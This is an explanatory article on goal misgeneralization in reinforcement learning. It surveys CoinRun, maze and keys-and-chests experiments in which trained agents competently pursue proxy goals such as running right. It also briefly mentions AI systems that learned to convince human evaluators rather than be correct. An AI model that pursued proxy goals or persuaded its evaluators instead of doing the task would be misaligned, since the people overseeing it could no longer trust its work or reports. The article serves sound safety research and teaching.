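# Goal misgeneralization in procedurally generated environments, and whether more varied training prevents it

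## Procedurally generated levels and what goal misgeneralization means

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but works towards the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and collects a coin at the right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the game and then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, even though it had only ever been rewarded for touching a coin.

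This happened because of something all 100,000 levels had in common. It is surprising at first, because variety usually fixes poor generalization and 100,000 levels provide a lot of it.

### Rewards, policies and level generators

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in CoinRun is a small colour image of the game, and chooses an action. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions; in CoinRun a neural network computes it. After each action the environment pays out a number, the reward, according to a reward function that the designer wrote. CoinRun's reward function is about as simple as they come: 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a factor gamma (γ) per step:

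return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the usual CoinRun setting of γ = 0.999, a coin reached at step 50 contributes about 9.5 to the return and a coin reached at step 500 about 6.1, so training mildly favors reaching the coin quickly. The usual training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), has the agent play many episodes and adjusts the network after each batch to make actions that brought more return than expected more likely. The network never receives a description of the goal, which shapes the policy only through the rewards the agent received on the levels it played.

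A level is one instance of an environment, such as one arrangement of platforms with a start and a coin. A level generator is a program that builds levels from random numbers, and it determines which features vary between levels and which stay the same. CoinRun's generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3 and then chooses, among other things, how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It always puts the character on the far left and the coin on the far right.

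Researchers started generating levels because fixed ones made their agents look more capable than they were. The long-standing benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games in which agents were trained and tested in the same environments. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of CoinRun, likens this to testing a classifier on its own training data. An agent can score well on such a benchmark by memorizing sequences of moves.

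In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing a level opened the next and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the sequence, the test scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

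### What more levels bought

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs before it plays unseen ones as well as familiar ones. They trained nine agents, eight of them on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw roughly two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps whatever the size of its set. The researchers then scored each agent over 10,000 episodes on its own training levels and 10,000 on new ones, and repeated the whole experiment five times. They ran it with two image-processing networks, a small three-layer one (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN). These are some of the mean scores:

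| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

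The paper gives no unit for these scores, but they are probably percentages of levels solved, since the coin is the only reward and its size is fixed. After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every familiar level and about two thirds of the new ones. The gap shrank steadily as training levels were added, and it shrank faster for the deeper network. At 4,000 levels it was about 12 points for the small network and under 2 for the deeper one. The pace also depended on the game. In RandomMazes, a maze game in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the deeper network (with a memory component added) scored 99 on familiar mazes but only 87 on new ones after training on 16,000 mazes. The gap closed only with 128,000 training mazes.

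CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a suite that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2019. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found the same pattern in most of the games, with as many as 10,000 levels needed to close the gap. Past a certain point, a larger training set often raised the score on the training levels themselves, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a larger set is harder to fit. They suggest that a wide spread of levels works as a curriculum, but they did not isolate the effect. Repeating the whole comparison takes too much computing time for routine use, because each size of set in each game needs a separate training run. They therefore recommend training on a single set of 500 levels (200 in the easy mode) and testing on the full range.

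That protocol is still in use. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 easy levels per game and tested them on 100 held-out ones. The paper also reports the score of a policy that picks its actions at random, which most earlier studies lacked. In CoinRun that score was 3.28 out of 10, so random actions reach the coin about a third of the time. The trained agents scored 5.72 on the held-out levels when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, but 3.57 when they always took the most likely action, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. This is a preprint by one researcher, and the low scores partly reflect a short training budget (8 million steps, where the Procgen paper recommends 25 million for easy levels). The random baseline still matters for goal misgeneralization, because diagnosing it starts from a low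 score on new levels, and a baseline is necessary to judge whether a score is low.

All these experiments drew their training and test levels from the same generator, which is the right design for measuring memorization. But the coin was therefore at the far right of every training and test level. An agent that heads for coins and an agent that runs to the right collect the same reward on such levels, so a score of 98 on new ones is equally good evidence for either. More levels from that generator would not have distinguished the two agents.

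Cobbe and colleagues list what the generator controls in each Procgen game, and the CoinRun list includes platform sections, crates and obstacles but not the coin. Ninja, another platformer, also keeps its mushroom at the end of the level. Running right would not work well in games whose generators vary the goal's position more. In Jumper, the carrot may be above or below the player, who has an on-screen compass for finding it, and a CoinRun variant from the 2018 paper scatters several coins at random over the platforms.

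### Two ways to fail, and a third that looks similar

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for a policy that is trained with a reward function R, the intended goal, and then faces a change in some aspect of its environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy now earns little reward under R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function R′, the proxy goal. In CoinRun, R is "reach the coin" and R′ is something like "go right".

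An agent can also do badly in a new situation because of a capability failure, which means it no longer acts competently towards any goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in the slides of their conference talk by altering the contrast of the images that the CoinRun agent receives. The levels and the coin are the same, but the images no longer resemble those the agent trained on.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training a partner bot visited them correctly, so following the bot earned reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after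 another, even though it could observe its past rewards. Getting stuck was the better outcome, because doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this environment, while following the wrong bot earns a large negative total. The main reason to treat goal misgeneralization separately from other failures is that a competent agent with the wrong goal can reach bad states that an incompetent one would rarely reach.

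Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do so. If the coin sat on a ledge that the agent could reach only with a kind of jump it had never learned, an agent that ran past it to the right-hand end could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. The two definitions agree on the standard cases. Both concern only behaviour, so neither requires the network to represent a goal, let alone want to attain it.

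Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the reward during training but stop correlating with it later. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorize moves and fail when the level changes. Adding levels can therefore turn an agent that fails incompetently into one skilled enough to misgeneralize its goal.

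A badly specified reward is a separate problem with similar symptoms, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing and the system learns to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems trained with feedback on their answers, which got better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but no better at being right. In CoinRun, the reward is specified correctly. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. One can tell the two problems apart by applying the training reward function in the new situation. A system with a misspecified reward scores high while doing something nobody wanted, whereas the agent that runs past the coin scores low.

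### Agents and devices

The definition depends on the phrase "appearing to optimize", which seems to leave the diagnosis to the judgment of whoever watches the videos. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the definition precise with a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can explain the same object mechanically or as something with beliefs and desires, and the better explanation depends on the case. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a supposed wish to reach the ground. A program that plays Go is easier to predict by assuming it wants to win, since that description is far shorter than a list of its weights.

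In the formal version, a device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. Orseau and colleagues worked in a gridworld, a small map of square cells with walls and four coloured balloons. A device there responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, according to a table. An agent is a goal (one of the balloons) together with nearly optimal pursuit of it: at each step it takes a best move towards the goal, except for some error rate. The test takes an observed path and computes two numbers. D is the probability of the path averaged over all devices, and A is its probability averaged over all candidate goals and error rates. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

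P(agent | path) = A / (A + D)

The test classified a system that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device. For a system that went straight to a balloon, it favored agent over device by a factor of roughly 900. It also classified a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away as an agent, because even a clumsy route through a difficult map is hard to produce with a simple table of reflexes. It classified a system that followed the walls as a device, though an onlooker might describe that behavior as purposeful. Random movement fit neither description well, and the test put the probability of a device at 0.92.

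Langosco and colleagues use A and D to restate their definition. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and A exceeds D, on average, over the paths it takes there. They checked the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld, with every accessible cell as a candidate goal. After the goal had moved, the probability of an agent was 0.9999 both for paths that went straight to its old position and for paths that went to its new one. This is expected, because the test only detects whether there is a goal, and the reward is needed to show whether it is the right one. To represent a capability failure, they used paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start for up to 50 steps and followed a memorized route only if they happened to cross it. The probability of an agent for these paths was 0.0674.

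These figures show only that the formula sorts clear-cut cases correctly. No trained network produced the paths; the researchers scripted them to imitate each type of behaviour. The misgeneralizing paths favoured the agent description by a factor of several million, while the capability failure favoured the device description by only about 14 to 1. Nobody tested the CoinRun agent this way. Langosco and colleagues explain that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. In the gridworld, one can list every cell as a possible goal and work out the best route to each, but no such list exists for a game that the agent sees as pixels.

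Later work has looked for measures that scale better. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness and also tests it in small-scale experiments. The measure has to avoid the trivial result that any behaviour maximizes some goal tailored to fit it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a limited problem for the agents-and-devices test, because Orseau and colleagues already present their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's priors. Still, a different list of candidate goals could lead to a different result for the same behaviour.

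A more practical check is whether an agent's choices are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in generated mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects in combinations they had not met in training. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to fit one score per object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. An agent that merely broke down in unfamiliar mazes would not be that predictable. However, the check assumes that the agent responds to the objects, so it would not reveal a goal such as "go right".

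### Levels that separate two goals

What remains is to say exactly what was missing from the 100,000 levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply the definition. Take a level θ, an intended goal and a proxy goal. Let Opt(intended, θ) be the set of policies that achieve the highest expected return in that level under the intended goal, and Opt(proxy, θ) the corresponding set for the proxy. The level is non-distinguishing if

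Opt(proxy, θ) ⊆ Opt(intended, θ)

The inclusion means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. If it fails, the level is distinguishing, meaning that some policy is optimal for the proxy goal but not for the intended goal.

Their example is a mouse in a maze. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. The level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner, because any quickest route to the corner is then a quickest route to the cheese. The level is distinguishing if the cheese is at the opposite end of the maze, because a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy but gets no cheese.

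The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently. Suppose the cheese lies partway along the only passage to the corner and the mouse eats it in passing. A mouse that stops at the cheese fails the proxy goal of reaching the corner, but the level is still non-distinguishing because every mouse that hurries to the corner gets the cheese on the way. The definition is meant to capture levels like this one, where training would never penalize pursuing the proxy goal.

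The full version includes a threshold C. A level counts as distinguishing only if some proxy-optimal policy falls short of the best achievable return by more than C. This shortfall is called regret, and some training methods use it to select levels. When C = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other, but a larger C allows levels in between, where pursuing the proxy reduces the return, but by no more than C.

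Both labels depend on which two goals are being compared. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle separates "reach the coin" from "go right", but not from "reach the yellow object" if the coin is the only yellow thing in the level.

Alpha is the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution. For ordinary CoinRun and the proxy "go right", alpha is zero however many levels the generator produces. Going from 100 levels to an unlimited supply raised the deeper network's score on new levels from 67 to 98 but left alpha at zero. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that training in an environment which is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. This outcome is possible but not certain because, when alpha is zero, the rewards favour neither goal, and which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn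 with the given network and training algorithm.

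## Four experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal

If no training level separates the intended goal from a proxy, researchers have to change the levels to see which one an agent has learned. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), who had met through the AI Safety Camp, did this with four small games. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented the results as the first explicit demonstrations of the problem in trained agents. Langosco and colleagues published a revised version in 2022, which replaced the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization", changed one of the games and added some measurements.

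Two of the games are based on ideas from 2019, when goal misgeneralization was still mostly hypothetical. Evan Hubinger suggested testing agents in altered mazes, and Matthew Barnett designed a game with keys and chests.

### The shared design

For each experiment, the researchers took a Procgen game and made two level generators that differed in one respect, such as the coin's position. They trained an agent with PPO on levels from one generator, then tested it on levels from the other without further training. Unless they state otherwise, they used 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, or 2,000 steps per level on average. One training run took about 30 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

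The network was a version of IMPALA-CNN with two outputs, one for the next action and one for an estimate of future reward. The researchers left out the memory component of the original design and showed the network one image at a time, so the agent chose every action from the current image alone. It kept no record of having passed a coin, and it could not detect during a test that its behaviour no longer earned reward.

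| Experiment | Training levels | Test levels | Intended goal | Apparent proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | reach the coin | go to the right-hand end |
| Maze I | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | reach the cheese | go to the upper right corner |
| Keys and Chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | open chests | collect keys |
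| Maze II | a yellow line, anywhere | a yellow gem and a red line, anywhere | reach the line (if the designer meant lines) | reach the yellow object |

### CoinRun: going in a direction

CoinRun needed the least preparation. The researchers kept the standard generator for training and changed only the test levels, where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The test layouts were also new to the agent, but it had trained on 100,000 levels, so unfamiliar layouts are unlikely to explain a low score.

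The agent sometimes bumped into the coin on its way to the end of the level, but often missed it. Shah and colleagues have published videos of their own agent doing the same. It dodges monsters until it reaches the end of the level, where the episode runs out of time with a reward of zero.

An agent that crosses a CoinRun level from left to right will touch some coins by luck, so the number it collects overstates its interest in them. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared the agent with a baseline that treats the coin as invisible, which shows how many coins an agent would miss if it hit them only by chance. The trained agent missed fewer coins than the baseline, so the usual summary, that it ignores the coin, is slightly too strong. The agent may have been weakly drawn to the coin, or the coin may have changed the image enough to alter some of the agent's jumps. We cannot tell which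 from the number of missed coins.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm (V-MPO), a network with memory, and just under 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as before. They trained the agent ten times from different random seeds and ran each version for 1,000 episodes. With the coin in the middle of the level, the agent still went to the end and typically ignored the coin. The failure is therefore not specific to PPO or to networks without memory, and adding more levels of the same kind did not prevent it. Moving the coin around in some of the training levels did help in both groups' experiments.

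The DeepMind group also tested its agent with an invisible coin, and the average reward was nearly the same as with a visible one. This differs from what Langosco and colleagues found. One agent had probably learned a slight response to the coin that the other had not, but too much else varied between the experiments to identify why. The scoring method probably does not explain the difference, because the coin is the only source of reward, so average reward also measures how often the agent reaches it. In both experiments, any response to the coin was far too weak to show that the agent's goal was to collect it.

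Koch and colleagues describe the proxy sometimes as moving right and sometimes as reaching the end of the level. Even the test levels can't distinguish these two goals, because the end of a CoinRun level is always on the right. Later experiments with the end wall are relevant to which goal the agent learned. The basic result requires only that the agent's behaviour followed a direction and that the reward did not depend on direction.

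### Maze I: going to a place

In the standard Procgen maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese that can be anywhere in the maze. For Maze I, the researchers changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested the mouse on the standard game. It still went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. Koch and colleagues describe this result in words and videos but don't give a success rate.

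They put Maze I in the same class as CoinRun, reasoning that moving up and to the right is also a simple pattern of actions. But that pattern is not enough to solve these mazes. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and considers the walls in random order, removing a wall only if no path connects the two sides yet. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells, and that route may well start down or to the left. A mouse that only moved up and right would soon be stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner in unfamiliar mazes, the agent had to find its way to a particular place. Maze I therefore shows better than CoinRun that the skill which survives the change can be demanding.

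The cheese experiment is weaker evidence in another respect, because the researchers put the cheese in the corner to provoke the failure, whereas CoinRun's designers had put the coin at the right-hand end for their own purposes. Shah and colleagues point out that they also constructed many of their own examples deliberately, and that such examples provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. CoinRun doesn't measure that likelihood either, but it shows that a designer can keep a feature of the levels constant without intending to teach the agent anything.

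Maze I also swaps the goal and the proxy in the idea it came from. Hubinger imagined an agent that learned to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marked the end, and was then tested in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. He was concerned that the agent would navigate skilfully to the arrow. The intended goal there was the place and the proxy was the visible object, whereas in Maze I the object is the intended goal and the agent learned the place as a proxy. An agent that goes to the usual place and ignores the object therefore fails in Maze I but would succeed in Hubinger's maze.

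### Keys and Chests: pursuing a means as an end

In CoinRun and Maze I, an agent could follow the proxy throughout training without losing any reward. Keys and Chests tests a less perfect proxy. The researchers built Barnett's game by adapting Heist, another Procgen environment. The agent walks through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, so keys are useful only for that purpose.

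In a training level with 5 keys and 10 chests, the agent can open one chest for each key it finds, up to 5. Chests are so common that it hardly has to look for them. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, the maximum is still 5, but half the keys are useless. The best policy is to stop collecting keys once it has enough for the remaining chests.

The trained agent kept collecting keys, making detours to gather them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it went after the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the upper right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The inventory episodes suggest that the agent was responding to the appearance of a key, since it had already collected the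 keys on display. During training, it could quickly use any key it picked up, so it probably had little chance to learn that a displayed key was different from one in the maze.

Barnett compared the game to human evolution. When calories were scarce, craving them helped our ancestors survive and have children. Calories are no longer scarce, but the craving remains and sometimes does harm. Similarly, the agent learned to seek keys when they were scarce and kept seeking them when they were plentiful.

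This proxy fits the definition of a non-distinguishing level less neatly than "go right" does. A policy that gathers every key and then stands still is optimal for collecting keys, but it opens only the chests it happens to cross. Most training levels therefore do separate "collect keys" from "open chests", and an agent that only collected keys would have earned very little reward. But the rewards did not determine how much an agent that also pursues chests should value keys, because overvaluing keys loses almost no reward as long as every key can open a chest.

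The loss of reward can be small in the test levels too. With the researchers' discount factor (γ = 0.999), a chest opened 100 steps late still contributes about 90% as much to the discounted return as it would have on time. The agent loses more if the episode ends before it gets back to the chests, or if it gets stuck on its inventory. In Langosco and colleagues' training curves, the average return is much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. That comparison is fair only if the agent can open about the same number of chests in both sets of levels, which depends on the numbers of keys and chests as well as their ratio.

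Barnett had hoped for a clearer failure, in which the agent navigated a large maze comfortably and collected many keys but opened few or no chests. He also proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, an ideal key collector and an ideal chest opener, to see which it resembled more. The agent clearly still opened chests, but Koch and colleagues report no such comparison, so it remains uncertain how far its priorities had shifted towards keys.

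Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture of goals in a game called Monster Gridworld. Apples earn a point and collisions with monsters lose one. Shields earn nothing, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone. The researchers trained agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. These agents kept gathering shields after destroying the monsters. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, although they did not pursue shields exclusively.

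Training contained the information needed to avoid this mistake. The agents had earned points for eating some apples and had never earned any for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in 25 steps, so training put little pressure on it to learn the difference. Keys and Chests has the same structure. In both games, the means to the reward (shields or keys) was useful for nearly all of every training episode.

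### Maze II: choosing between two features

In Maze II, the target was in a random place in every training maze, so the agent could not find it by following a direction or going to a fixed spot. It had to respond to how the target looked. The target was a yellow line, and colour and shape identified it equally well throughout training. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the object that matched the target's colour and the one that matched its shape.

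Langosco and colleagues report that the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the preference is not a sampling fluke. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem consistently went to a yellow star instead of a red gem. Both results look like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the preference but found a problem with the later experiment: shrinking the image for the network made the line invisible about half the time, and the gem only about 20% of the time.

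It is also less clear in Maze II that the agent made a mistake. CoinRun's reward function provides a fixed standard for judging this, because it rewards touching a coin wherever the coin is. Maze II rewards reaching a yellow line, but the test mazes don't contain one, so someone first has to decide how the reward function extends to yellow gems and red lines. "Reach lines" and "reach yellow things" are both possible extensions, since each agrees with every reward the agent received in training.

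Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice a failure if it is meant to collect lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek apply the same condition. A designer who wanted yellow objects would have been pleased with the same agent, and one who had never thought about red lines might not have known which they preferred until the case came up.

One could object that the training rewards in CoinRun also favoured neither goal. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick the coin, but argue that this is what makes the problem difficult. They compare it to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour in a fixed environment. Similarly, many reward functions fit the history of actions and rewards that shaped a trained agent.

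Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the best behaviour. The rest matters because the same behaviour may be best under two reward functions in one environment but not in another. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer can reduce this second kind of ambiguity by watching the same person in environments that work differently. A distinguishing level serves the same purpose in training.

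The objection is therefore right that the CoinRun agent did not misread its evidence, but an agent can learn the "wrong goal" without doing so. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, it need only behave capably while earning little reward, which presupposes that the reward function is well defined in the test levels. CoinRun and Maze I clearly meet this definition. Keys and Chests meets it to a lesser degree, since the agent still did part of what was rewarded. Maze II meets it only once someone has specified what the yellow line stood for. Until then, it is more accurate to say that the agent generalized by colour, or at least towards the yellow object.

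Maze II, unlike the other games, isolates an influence on the agent's choice other than the reward. The reward did not distinguish between colour and shape in training, and neither object had a fixed position that could have favoured it. An agent with no preference would have chosen each object about equally often, but this one chose the gem roughly eight times as often as the line. The cause may have been the gem's colour, its greater visibility, or some accident of the training run.

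## Which proxy goal an agent learns, and what its network computes

The Maze II agent chose the yellow gem over the red line about nine times out of ten, although its rewards had favoured neither colour nor shape. A task is underspecified when several solutions fit the training data equally well. CoinRun is underspecified because the coin and the right-hand end of the level predict the reward equally well in every training level, and the same is true of the cheese and the corner in Maze I.

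On such levels the rewards do not favour either goal, so other factors determine which one the network learns. The network's architecture, the format of the images and the algorithm are the same in every run and tend to favour the same solutions, which researchers call inductive bias. The starting weights and the order of the levels vary at random, so two runs of the same program can produce agents with different goals.

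Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in these environments if the inductive bias doesn't match the intended behaviour. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might be easier because it uses features that are simpler, or that the network is biased towards for some other reason. It might also be denser, meaning the agent achieves part of it more often.

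### Simpler goals and denser rewards

CoinRun fits the idea that agents learn simpler goals. Running right requires much the same action in nearly every image, while going to the coin requires the network to find a small object and relate its position to the character's. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests why training might favor simpler goals. If a goal takes fewer of the network's parameters to specify, more parameters are free to take any value, so the networks that pursue this goal fill a larger region of the space of possible weights, and a training algorithm that searches the space is more likely to land there. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a plane of possible networks, while fixing two leaves only a line.

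The post proposes ways to test this, such as disturbing and retraining hundreds of copies of a network, but reports no experiments. A commenter suggests that the order of learning matters more than the size of the regions, and that a network may adopt whichever useful rule it can learn fastest. Tree Gridworld, another game that Shah and colleagues built, fits both explanations. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. At first it chopped trees no matter how many were left, and only later did it learn to stop when about six remained. Training favored replacing the simple rule because it eventually reduced the agent's reward, which "go right" never did for the CoinRun agent during training.

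The conjecture is hard to test further without a measure of a goal's simplicity that doesn't depend on which goal the agent learned. In Maze I, for example, reaching the corner takes as much route-finding as reaching the cheese, but once the result is known, it is easy to argue that the corner is simpler because its position is fixed.

The evidence that agents favor denser goals is weaker. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent in Keys and Chests may have learned to value keys because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward. But those agents were rewarded for the proxy, whereas the Keys and Chests agent was never rewarded for collecting a key. A skilled agent also opens a chest for every key it collects in training,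 so for that agent keys are not much denser than chests. Density could matter more early in training, when the agent picks up keys by accident and seldom reaches a chest while holding one. None of the four experiments varied density on its own.

### The critic and the actor in CoinRun

A proxy can also act like a denser reward inside the training algorithm. Researchers call the network's two outputs the actor, which chooses the actions, and the critic, which estimates how much return the agent will still collect from the current image. After each action, the algorithm compares the critic's estimates before and after it:

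δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the action, V(s) is the critic's estimate before it, and V(s′) is the estimate after it. A positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic's estimate. PPO combines these differences over several steps and makes actions with a positive total more likely. The actor can therefore learn from changes in the critic's estimate long before the agent reaches the coin, so the image features the critic responds to can affect what the actor learns.

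Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The estimate was also at least as sensitive to small changes in the pixels of the wall at the end of the level as to changes in those of the coin. The critic had learned to predict reward near that wall, which was accurate throughout training because the coin always lay next to it.

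To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it, while one whose goal is to move right should continue. The ordinary test levels cannot distinguish these goals. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. The actor's proxy is therefore better described as "move right" than as "reach the end of the level", which is closer to the critic's proxy.

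Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic. The two outputs also had to learn different things, since in front of the wall the correct estimate was high and the correct action was to move right. Every successful training episode ended there, so neither output was trained on the other side of the wall, and both continued as they had been trained to. The difference does not make the agent's behaviour contradictory, because PPO uses the critic only during training.

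The result still matters to anyone trying to learn an agent's goal by inspecting its critic. Even if a critic assigned value only to the coin, the actor might not pursue it. Langosco and colleagues warn that such differences between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true values. The critic's estimates also don't explain why the CoinRun agent collected slightly more coins than chance would predict, since they show no sign that coins attracted it.

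### Colour, shape and the random seed

The gem in Maze II was easier to see than the line, so it was unclear whether the agent chose the gem for its colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference in a simpler version of the experiment, which used 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, drew the objects in pure colours, and ended the episode when the agent touched either object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line again preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the line's poor visibility can't fully explain the preference.

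They then trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. An agent heading for one object also stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

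Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, though others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape doesn't explain this, because a green line matches yellow no better than a red line does.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives colours. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid alone. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both, and the line also has the shape it was trained on. The reward does not determine which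 grid an agent comes to rely on.

The red line did not divide the agents in the same way. The researchers suspected this was because of the maze backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three grids. When they trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

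Agents' preferences between the red and green lines accounted for only a little over half of the variation in their preferences between the red line and the yellow gem (R² = 0.56), so the colour grid does not seem to explain everything. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one colour grid. They expected no misgeneralization, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. They say they cannot explain this.

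The role of the random seed is much better established than the role of the grids. In their largest experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and again varied only the seed. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another seemed to ignore the colour blue, and a third did worse than random movement when the lines were pure red, green or blue, although it strongly favoured purple ones. The researchers were looking for oddities, and a search of 512 agents across 11 tests will turn up some by chance. They dismiss one finding, an agent with circular preferences, for this reason. Chance does not explain a strong preference over 1,000 levels. A test of one trained agent is therefore weak evidence about the goals that other agents would learn from the same training procedure.

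### Making a proxy easier to detect

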